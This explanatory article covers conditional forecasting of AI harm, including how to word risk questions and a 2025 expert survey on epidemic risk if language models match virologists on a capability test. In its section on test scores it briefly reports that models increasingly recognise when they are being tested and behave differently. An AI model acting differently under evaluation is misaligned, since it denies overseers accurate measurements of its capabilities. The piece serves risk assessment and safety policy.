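# Forecasting AI harm conditional on the results of capability tests

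## Capability tests, risk estimates and thresholds

Conditional forecasting of AI harm is a method for estimating how dangerous an AI model would be if it could do certain things. Researchers choose a possible test result, such as a model outscoring a team of virologists on questions about laboratory work. They ask specialists and skilled forecasters how likely a serious harm would be if a model reached that result, then compare the answer with the same people's estimate without that assumption. The more the first estimate exceeds the second, the more strongly the respondents regard the result as a sign of danger.

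Conditional forecasting matters because companies and governments already act on test results. Decisions about whether to release a model rely partly on them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts. But nobody has measured how often a given score leads to a given harm, and nobody can for the worst harms, because they have not happened. People therefore have to judge how likely a score is to lead to harm, and a conditional forecast states that judgment as a number that others can check and dispute.

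### What a capability test measures

A capability test measures what an AI model can do, or what it can help people do. The most common form is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks, such as multiple-choice questions or software problems, with a scoring rule. In an expert comparison, specialists attempt the same problems as the model, and researchers compare the scores. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model and compare how many succeed. The improvement from having the model is called uplift.

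Trials do not always find uplift. In 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 5.2% of the participants with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

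None of these results is a probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as a source of risk rather than the risk itself, because harm also depends on what attackers do and how well their targets can defend themselves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that splits the probability of a harmful scenario into three factors: the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone misuses it. A capability test mainly provides evidence about the first factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test proves a model has a dangerous skill, the chance that anyone misuses it this year is 1 in 100, and the chance that misuse leads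 to serious harm is 1 in 10. The probability of harm is then 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks misuse is ten times as likely would get 1 in 100 from the same test result.

The score may also fail to measure the capability properly, and Bengio and colleagues list several reasons. When many models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates them. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Test conditions also differ from real use, where, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, objectives are often fuzzy and outcomes hard to measure. Even when a score is sound, harm need not change in proportion to it. For example, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, notes that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model does.

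A high score can overstate the danger if no attacker wants the capability or if defences are good, while a low score can understate it if the test leaves out the kind of help attackers would use.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For instance, a developer might commit to tighter security and real-time monitoring if a model proves able to meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon.

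A risk threshold is a stated limit on the acceptable probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a well-known example from aviation. Under a US rule, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That is about one such failure in 114,000 years of continuous flying. The rule leaves the manufacturer to work out which designs meet the limit.

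Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they concern what society cares about and allow a cyberattack and an epidemic to be compared in the same units. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, whereas developers can already test a model's capabilities. The researchers therefore recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable, then building a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm. The capability threshold is set at the level where the model's estimated risk would exceed the acceptable limit, and day-to-day decisions can then rely mostly on that threshold. The researchers want the risk estimates to be only one of several considerations in setting it.

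The third step of this procedure requires a forecast of how likely the harm would be if a model reached a given level of capability and no new safeguards were in place. Developers have mostly not published such forecasts. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers' safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to manage severe risks, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm but, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Readers of such a policy can learn which capabilities trigger tighter safeguards, but not whether the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at that point at one in ten or one in ten thousand.

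### Baseline estimates, conditional forecasts and the risk ratio

The forecasts involve two events. The outcome, H, is the harm, with its size and time window: say, an epidemic of human origin that kills more than 100,000 people and begins in 2028. The condition, C, is the hypothetical test result that the forecaster has to assume. From these come the quantities that researchers ask for or calculate:

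- P(H), the baseline estimate: the forecaster's probability of the outcome without assuming any test result.
- P(C): the probability that the condition holds, in other words that a model gets the result by the stated date.
- P(H|C), the conditional forecast: the probability of the outcome on the assumption that the condition holds.
- P(H|not C): the probability of the outcome on the assumption that the condition does not hold.
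- The risk ratio, P(H|C)/P(H): the conditional forecast divided by the baseline estimate.

The vertical bar in P(H|C) means "given", so P(H|C) is the probability of outcome H given condition C. It measures how often the outcome occurs among the cases where the condition holds, and equals P(H and C)/P(C), provided that P(C) is not zero.

Suppose it rains on 20 of a commuter's 100 working days. The commuter is late for work on 12 of the rainy days and 8 of the 80 dry days. The probability of being late is therefore 12/20, or 60%, given rain, and 8/80, or 10%, given dry weather. Overall, the commuter is late on 20 of the 100 days, or 20%.

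These figures have to fit together, and the rule that connects them is the law of total probability. The overall probability of an outcome is the average of its probability with the condition and its probability without it, each weighted by how likely that case is:

P(H) = P(C) × P(H|C) + P(not C) × P(H|not C)

For the commuter, the baseline is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2. Because the baseline is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, it must lie between them.

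The risk ratio here is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. It compares a rainy day with a day whose weather is unknown, which might also be rainy. Compared with a day known to be dry, rain makes lateness six times as likely. Epidemiologists usually use "risk ratio" for this second comparison. The two ratios differ more when the condition is likely. If the commuter moves to a city where it rains on 90 days in 100, and is late just as often as before on each kind of day, the baseline becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. The risk ratio drops to about 1.1, although rain has the same effect on the commuter. Similarly, a low risk ratio for a capability test can mean that forecasters think the capability is harmless, or that they think it is dangerous and already expect models to have it, and readers need P(C) to distinguish the two.

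A ratio also does not show the size of the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It therefore helps to see the two probabilities alongside the ratio. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's annual probability of a large human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, a ratio of five, on the assumption of one test result.

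None of this arithmetic involves causes. A row of wet umbrellas by the office door raises the probability that the commuter will be late about as much as rain does, even though the umbrellas don't cause the delay.

### Why the link from score to harm rests on judgment

An insurer can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. The catastrophes at issue here have left no such records, and Jackson and colleagues add that near misses are poorly documented too. Researchers therefore have to ask for opinions, and these estimates are hard to check because everybody is trying to avoid the outcomes that would show whether they were right.

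The absence of disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. The bound is loose, though. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, ten years will pass without it about 90% of the time. If the chance is 0.2%, that rises to about 98%. A decade without the event is likely under both estimates, so it does little to show which is right, even though one is five times the other.

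Past data may also become less useful as AI spreads. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks made without AI to become harder to find, and researchers need those cases to estimate how much difference AI makes.

Forecasters of wars and political crises have long worked under similar constraints. Statistical models match or beat human judgment in many areas. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) explains that they are hard to build for events such as nuclear war and bioterrorism because past cases are few and difficult to classify. People therefore still do most of the forecasting in that field, and algorithms combine their answers.

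Researchers obtain such judgments by elicitation, a procedure for getting probability estimates from people that is structured to limit known biases. In the Delphi method, for example, participants give estimates separately, see the others' answers, and then revise their own. Murray and colleagues use a modified version and ask for a most likely value and an interval around it, so that participants can express uncertainty. Elicitation cannot add information that the participants lack. Jackson and colleagues see it partly as a way to compensate for tests that don't measure what a risk estimate needs, and warn that relying on it too heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment.

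One reason to ask for a conditional forecast follows from the law of total probability. A baseline estimate of a harm's probability combines a view about how fast AI will advance with a view about how dangerous the advance would be. Two people can both put a harm at 1% if one is sure that models will pass the test but expects little harm to result, and the other thinks that a pass is unlikely but would be terrible. They would want very different policies if a model passed, but only their conditional forecasts would show this disagreement.

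The other reason is practical. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that a decision-maker can learn little from an unconditional 20% forecast about whether any particular action would change the odds, and they recommend building forecasts around conditional questions. They mostly mean conditions that someone chooses, such as an investment or a diplomatic strategy. A developer observes a test result rather than choosing it, so a forecast conditional on the result doesn't directly show which safeguard would work. It can still help the developer judge how worried to be once the result is in, and the developer can decide how to respond before running the test.

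### Domain experts and superforecasters

Most studies question two groups. One is domain experts, who know the field in which the harm would occur. The 46 in the Forecasting Research Institute study worked in biosecurity or biology, and 27 of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Domain experts know which steps between a capability and a harm are hard, which need laboratory practice, and where defences are weak. Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues thought that a meaningful estimate also requires a good understanding of AI, and that very few people have both kinds of knowledge.

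Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year the group gave the name to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, as Mellers and colleagues recount. The organisers scored accuracy by the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Superforecasters should therefore be skilled at estimating probabilities, which includes starting from how often similar things have happened and resisting overconfidence.

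There is a little evidence that this skill carries over to AI and biology. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone and 40% to succeed if they also had language models. The superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%, much nearer to the actual results of 6.6% and 5.2%, although they too expected an uplift that the trial did not find. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this evidence is suggestive at most. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) mentions a similar case, in which practised amateurs on a forecasting platform appear to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several questions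 during the pandemic.

All of those questions were resolved within months or a few years, so the forecasts could be scored. Skill at telling a 10% chance from a 30% chance may not extend to telling 0.1% from 1%, and no tournament of ordinary length includes enough rare disasters to test this. Jackson and colleagues also leave open whether superforecasters can judge technical matters, such as how much a model helps with one particular step of a cyberattack. Neither group is clearly the better judge, which is a good reason to ask both and look at where they differ.

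Conditional forecasts of AI harm raise three questions. What probabilities do people give when researchers ask for them? Are these forecasts sound, meaning that they obey the rules of probability and that people revise them as they said they would once actual test results arrive? And can the forecasts justify setting a safety threshold at one level of capability rather than another?

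## How a conditional risk question is written

People's probability estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Asked "If AI becomes good at biology, how likely is a pandemic?", one forecaster might answer 90%, because models are already good at biology and natural pandemics keep happening. Another might answer 0.1%, thinking of a terrorist attack next year. These two may not disagree about anything, so the writer has to decide what "good at biology" requires, which models count, what sort of pandemic counts, and by when. Otherwise nobody can compare the answers or tell later whether the condition held and the outcome occurred.

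### The test and the pass mark

A usable condition names a test and the score that counts as passing. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, a pass mark of "expert level" would be too vague because it could mean at least two different scores. One is the median virologist's score. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, and that the first model to beat the median virologist came out in February 2024. The other is the score of the best of five teams of virologists, a much harder mark that the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its biology survey. Most participants expected models to reach it only after 2030, although OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A forecaster who had the easier mark in mind would have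 been assuming something that was already true.

For the same reason, neither mark suits a question written now. Once a forecaster knows that a model has passed, assuming a pass adds no information, and the conditional forecast should equal the baseline estimate. A high success rate in a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial would still add information, since very few novices succeeded in 2025. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine such a repeat with newer models but the same design, tasks and number of participants. In one version, 25% of the novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those with only the internet. Without the second figure, a 25% success rate could just mean that the trial had recruited better novices.

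The writer also has to specify how the question resolves if nobody repeats the trial. If that counted as "condition not met", P(H|not C) would mix worlds in which the models failed to help with worlds in which no one checked. It is cleaner to void the question if nobody repeats the trial.

*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), an essay on using conditional questions to draw out what experts believe, gives another rule: the condition must not share its measurement criteria with the outcome. "If terrorists use AI to start an epidemic, how likely is an epidemic?" would produce an enormous risk ratio but no useful information, because the condition already includes the outcome.

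Forecasters can give different answers when roughly the same idea is carefully defined in two ways. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters estimated long-run risks to humanity. Rose Hadshar and the institute describe a follow-up survey in which 23 AI experts gave two conditional forecasts of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 6% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or changes the world as profoundly. It was 3% if "transformative AI" arrives, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The experts' baseline estimate was about 2%, so the risk ratios are 3 and 1.5. The superforecasters gave 1% in both cases. With so few experts, the difference may be partly noise, but it is as large as many of the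 effects such surveys try to measure.

### Which models count, and when

The word "AI" in the original question could cover an unreleased model, a model the public can use through a website, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If an unreleased model passes the test, the capability exists, but outsiders cannot yet use it. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. Test results also depend on how the testers set up the model. Active Site removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models in its trial, so the trial did not simply measure how much help an ordinary customer would get.

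A question also needs a date for the test result and a period in which the harm would occur. An early pass implies fast progress, so a forecaster who assumes that models pass in 2027 should expect stronger models in 2029 than one who assumes they pass in late 2028. The time between the test result and the harm period also matters, because attackers need time to learn of a capability and use it.

Small differences in wording can blur whether a condition refers to when models gained a capability or when someone tested for it. In a chart caption in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the biology survey, the condition is that models achieved the results in the first quarter of 2026. In the caption for the same chart in the institute's newsletter, it is that someone performed the evaluation in that quarter. A test in early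 2026 might reveal a capability that models had already had for a year, which would give attackers an extra year of experience by 2028.

Longer windows produce higher probabilities, but not always by much. Assuming general AI by 2070, the tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, whereas the experts' estimate rose only from 6% to 7%. Readers also need to know whether a figure is annual or cumulative, because a risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 7% over five years.

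When nobody knows when the condition will be met, the window can start from that date, whenever it comes. For example, on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, the question *will an engineered pandemic have infected one billion people* runs until five years after artificial general intelligence arrives. Forecasters then do not have to guess how many years would remain between the condition and a fixed end date. However, everyone has to agree on when the condition was met, which is easy for a published trial and hard for general intelligence.

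### The harm and AI's part in it

A question about a pandemic should specify its size, because the size can change the answer more than the condition does. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and a 0.38% chance that by then it would reduce the human population below 5,000. For 2030, the figures were 0.01% and 0.0001%, a hundredfold difference.

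The unit of harm also matters, because a billion infections with a mild virus might kill fewer people than a small outbreak of a deadly one. Parry and colleagues counted an outbreak if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so an outbreak with few deaths but very expensive lockdowns would qualify.

The writer then has to decide whether the outcome counts only if AI contributed to it. The biology surveys asked about "human-caused" epidemics, and the definition Parry and colleagues used includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Such an outcome is easier to resolve than one that requires AI's help, because investigators may never learn what an attacker asked a model. But the baseline then includes epidemics unrelated to AI, which makes the risk ratio smaller. Suppose a forecaster's estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, and 0.2 percentage points of each figure come from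 accidents without AI. The remaining risk rises from 0.1% to 1.3%, a factor of 13 rather than 5.

The baseline question has to use the same definition as the conditional question. The tournament's baseline question was about extinction caused by AI, but the later conditional question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and did not specify a cause. Superforecasters who answered both gave a median of 0.225% on the baseline question and 1% on the conditional one, which the write-up describes as more than a fourfold increase. Most respondents probably took the second question to be about AI. If they took it literally, though, the proper comparison is with extinction from all causes, which the tournament's superforecasters also put at 1% by 2100, so the condition would have made no difference.

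### What else to hold fixed

A model that helped novices make viruses would alarm governments, which might respond before anyone was harmed. Unless the question specifies whether to account for that response, some forecasters will include it in their estimates and others will not.

Forecasts can depend heavily on which safeguards the question assumes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biology survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies prevented users from circumventing safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported a similar pattern among 272 experts. If organisations and governments kept their existing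 practices but added no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic safeguards, only five types stayed above 10%.

A developer can hold safeguards fixed to estimate how much danger a capability would create if nobody responded, as in Koessler and colleagues' procedure for setting a capability threshold. Someone trying to predict what will happen would instead let the safeguards vary.

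With these decisions made, the vague question becomes:

> Suppose researchers repeat Active Site's 2025 trial in 2027, with the same design, tasks and number of participants. They use the three highest-scoring language models on a named public ranking on 1 January 2027, with biosecurity safeguards removed. By 31 December 2027 they report that at least 25% of the novices with models completed all three core tasks, against no more than 7% of those with only the internet. Assume that AI developers and governments keep today's safeguards and add no others. What is the probability that an epidemic begins in 2029, causes more than 100,000 deaths within two years by the World Health Organization's estimate, and that a named panel judges, before the end of 2033, that it more likely than not came from a laboratory accident or a deliberate release? The question is void if nobody runs the trial.

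Two people with the same documents should now resolve this question the same way, partly because the panel makes the hardest judgment, which is whether humans caused the epidemic. Investigators still had not settled this for COVID-19 years after it appeared. Governments will probably change some rule before 2029, which would make the assumption about safeguards false. The forecast could still inform a decision, but nobody could strictly score it. A writer who cares more about scoring would drop the assumption and accept that each forecaster will guess at the response.

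### Outcomes chosen because they are easy to resolve

Every repair narrows the question, and the outcome that is easiest to resolve may not be the one people care about. Forecasting tournaments developed under this constraint. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the superforecasting programme needed questions that would resolve quickly because its purpose was to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments. Extreme risks don't suit such questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

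A question writer can choose a part of a harm that could in principle be counted, such as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The philosopher Toby Ord's "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, covers more possibilities but gives the writer nothing to measure. Ord put the risk of such a catastrophe from AI at 10% by 2120, while the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100. Part of that gap may come from the different definitions and dates.

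A more drastic response is to forecast something that merely tends to accompany harm. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) used public concern in opinion polls as a stand-in for AI's impact. Polls are cheap, and their results appear within months. But public concern follows news coverage, so it could rise after a frightening demonstration that hurt nobody, and it would not rise after a lethal attack if nobody discovered AI's role. A test result could therefore have a high risk ratio for concern and a low one for deaths. The biology surveys that followed used questions about deaths instead, but those questions will almost certainly resolve "no" whichever forecasters are right.

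An intermediate step on the way to the harm is a better stand-in than a poll. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about outbreaks and about novices' ability to complete a full procedure for making a virus. Forecasters thought the trial's results were more informative about the novices' ability, which makes sense because an outbreak also requires an accident or someone who wants to cause one. A risk ratio for the intermediate step will therefore usually overstate the ratio for the final harm.

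### A probability or a multiplier, one condition or a ladder

Respondents can state the conditional forecast as a new probability, such as 1.5%, or as a multiplier, such as "five times as likely". Multipliers suit people who have a view about the effect of a capability but little idea of the absolute risk. However, a forecaster with a baseline of 30% who answers "five times" has implied an impossible probability of 150%. Multipliers are also ambiguous unless the question specifies the comparison, because "five times as likely" could be relative to the baseline or to a world in which the models fail the test.

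The same beliefs can also produce different group results in the two formats. For example, three forecasters might raise their estimates from 0.1% to 1%, from 0.3% to 0.6%, and from 1% to 1.5%. The median probability rises from 0.3% to 1%, a ratio of 3.3, but the median of their individual multipliers (10, 2 and 1.5) is 2. When a survey reports only median probabilities, readers can't tell how much a typical respondent's own estimate rose.

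A question can specify one test result or a series of rising scores. Parry and colleagues used a series. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of novices with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The risk rises fairly steadily, by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success. A single question about the 50% result would have given the same top figure, but it could not have distinguished this steady rise from a sudden jump at, say, 40%, and someone setting a threshold wants to know where the risk jumps. However, respondents who see all the scores at once can tell that their answers are supposed to rise, so a smooth curve may partly reflect a wish to look consistent.

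Asking for estimates at several levels of capability takes a lot of work, especially when researchers split the path to harm into steps. Murray and colleagues ask for an estimate of each quantity in their risk model at five levels. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a ransomware model with ten quantities required 50 answers from each expert. Each answer consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them, and a rationale. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped any step whose probability was already at least 85% without AI. Workshops on such questions have also shown that it is sometimes unclear how test scores correspond to steps of an attack.

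### Asking about both branches

Researchers can ask experts only for P(H) and P(H|C), or also for P(C) and P(H|not C). The extra answers let them recalculate the baseline, P(H), using the law of total probability. In Molly's example, an expert first gives an outcome a 10% probability. The expert then considers a related event and estimates the probability of that event, and of the outcome with and without it. Those three estimates imply a baseline of 13%. Molly treats the discrepancy as useful information because it suggests that thinking about the event changed the expert's mind. It could equally be a mistake, and the only way to find out is to show the expert both figures.

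Forecasting platforms have made the two branches a standard format. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes how a user links two existing yes-or-no questions, a "parent" that supplies the condition and a "child" that supplies the outcome. Forecasters answer the child question twice, once assuming the parent resolves "yes" and once assuming "no". In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not.

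Because the parent and the child are also ordinary questions, the platform can collect all four probabilities, though different people may answer each question. Metaculus later allowed the answer to the child question to be a number or a date, but the parent still had to be a yes-or-no question. Forecasters could then estimate, for example, the number of deaths from epidemics in 2029 with and without a given trial result.

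The platform scores only the forecasts for the branch that comes true. If the trial finds little uplift, it leaves the "if yes" forecasts unscored. The gap between the branches doesn't measure a causal effect, because the platform advises that the parent question's outcome may cause the child's or some other factor may drive both.

### Very small probabilities

Most of the harms at issue have annual probabilities well below 1%, where people have the least practice at estimating. Before the Active Site results came out, the middle half of forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues gave probabilities from 0.005% to 1% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, a 200-fold range.

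*High impact low probability events*, a 2026 review, describes how people tend to neglect unlikely events beforehand and overestimate them after a vivid disaster. Being asked about such an event may have a similar effect. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, in which the organisers of the 2022 tournament set out their research plans, notes that people often treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when prompted to consider them. A conditional question draws attention to the risk and also supplies a reason for alarm. Some of the increase from baseline to conditional forecast could come from the extra attention, and a control question with a harmless condition would help to show how much.

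The units of the answer can matter even more. In a survey connected with the tournament, college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the organisers showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. Because the follow-up changed both the units and the examples, it is unclear which caused the drop. Experts and superforecasters should be less susceptible because they have firmer views and more practice with probabilities, but even a thousandth of that effect, a factor of 600, would be far larger than the fivefold increases in the biology survey.

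*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a 2025 study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found a much milder effect in the same direction. People who estimated how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche sometimes gave lower answers than people who gave a percentage chance. Whether they estimated slopes or days made no significant difference. The median answers ran from 5% to 90%, so the study provides little evidence about risks of one in a thousand.

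Its answer slider also accepted only whole numbers, which can distort forecasts of small risks. A forecaster who believes that a risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% has to enter 0 or 1 for the baseline and 1 or 2 for the conditional forecast. The forecaster's actual risk ratio is 5, but the ratio calculated from these entries is 1, 2 or undefined.

Severity scales can have a related problem. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who divided it evenly would put 20% on catastrophe. The reported figures are also means, which a few high answers can dominate. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the mean is about 5% and the median is 0.1%. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 types of risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic safeguards. They may believe this,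 but the format makes very low answers hard to obtain. The researchers caution that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move individual risks across the 10% line.

Some evidence suggests that fine distinctions are worth collecting from skilled people. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, helped to analyse more than 760,000 geopolitical forecasts by rounding them and checking how much accuracy fell. In an article by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, he reports that precision helped most for very small probabilities, and gives 5% versus 2% as an example of a difference that matters for policy. Those probabilities are still much larger than 0.3% or 0.03%. For estimates that small, a sensible survey would accept decimals, show each answer as both a percentage and "1 in X", and let respondents revise it if the two look different to them.

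## The 2025 study of biological risk if language models pass certain tests

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters conditional questions about biological risk between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Bridget Williams, Luca Righetti, Josh Rosenberg and ten colleagues published the results in July 2025. The institute describes the study as the largest so far of expert views on how language models might enable people to use biological weapons.

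Participants first estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a certain level of capability. They also answered questions about scenarios with safeguards in place.

The median expert's estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% assuming that a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Several other scenarios raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts'. Because the study counted only epidemics that killed more than 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points come to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

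| What the experts assumed | Median annual probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline estimate) | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |
| A model matches the top team of virologists | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| The same, plus model safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

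SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the test with the Center for AI Safety. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include an image (AI Frontiers, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 2025). The virologists based many questions on problems in their own experiments and tried to write questions that would be hard to answer with a web search. A question might describe a failed experiment and ask which explanations fit.

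SecureBio's test covers practical know-how about working with viruses, but leaves out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. A vaccine researcher needs this know-how, and so would someone trying to cause an epidemic.

Scores look low partly because a question can have several correct options, and the person or model has to select all of them to get the mark. This helps explain why the virologists averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access.

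The argument for treating a high score as a warning is that the test covers tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by working in a laboratory rather than from papers. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the survey, told TIME that safety experts have long seen troubleshooting as a major obstacle for terrorist groups. If a chatbot can do the troubleshooting, many more people might overcome it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates the test as substantially more informative about real-world risk than two other common biology benchmarks, partly because it targets tacit knowledge.

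A written test can only show that a model knows what to advise. A beginner also has to ask the right question and physically carry out the answer. Novices in Active Site's later trial got no statistically significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

### How the comparison with virologists works

SecureBio first compared models with individual virologists. Each expert answered questions in their own speciality that they had not helped to write or review, and SecureBio compared the models' results on the same questions. Because the experts answered only part of the test, a model's overall score is not directly comparable with an expert's, and the share of experts it beats on the questions they answered is more useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat 53% of the experts and its later model o1 beat 89%, according to AI Frontiers. The next model, o3, scored 43.8% on the test and beat 94% of the experts, according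 to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*.

The survey's threshold, matching the best of five teams, is slightly arbitrary because it depends on how many teams the researchers recruited as well as on how good virologists are. The best of ten teams would probably have scored higher.

The respondents also had to predict when models would reach a score that nobody had yet measured. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that it later ran the comparison with teams in response to the survey's findings.

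### The condition held before the study came out

By April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, o3 had matched the top team. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, and most experts had expected the study's capabilities in general to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

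The obvious explanation is that the respondents underestimated AI, but they may also have overestimated virologists. Someone who had not seen any results could easily assume that a good team of virologists would answer most of the questions correctly, and therefore expect models to take years to match them.

A biologist can misjudge when models will reach some level and still be right about what would follow, so the respondents' mistake about the date does not directly discredit the 1.5%. But it does affect what they were likely to picture. Someone who expects models to match the best virologists in the 2030s would think a model that did so by early 2026 must be extraordinary, presumably at many other things too, such as guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. The model that actually did so was o3, a chatbot that did very well on this test. If respondents had a more powerful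 system in mind, 1.5% is too high for a world with o3.

The error could also be in the opposite direction, since people who underestimate models may also underestimate how much the models help an attacker. The first possibility seems more likely because the novices in Active Site's trial gained so little, but the survey alone is not enough to tell.

TIME's headline said that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The survey supports a narrower claim, because the experts gave both of their estimates before seeing any results. The April 2025 results provided new evidence about o3's abilities but did not increase the danger, because o3 had those abilities before anyone tested it. The survey does not show whether the experts then raised their estimates to 1.5%, and the institute told TIME that it planned to ask them.

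### Where scores stand in 2026

Leading models have since scored well above o3. In April 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. It was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every individual expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations in June, scored about 54%, the highest score in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

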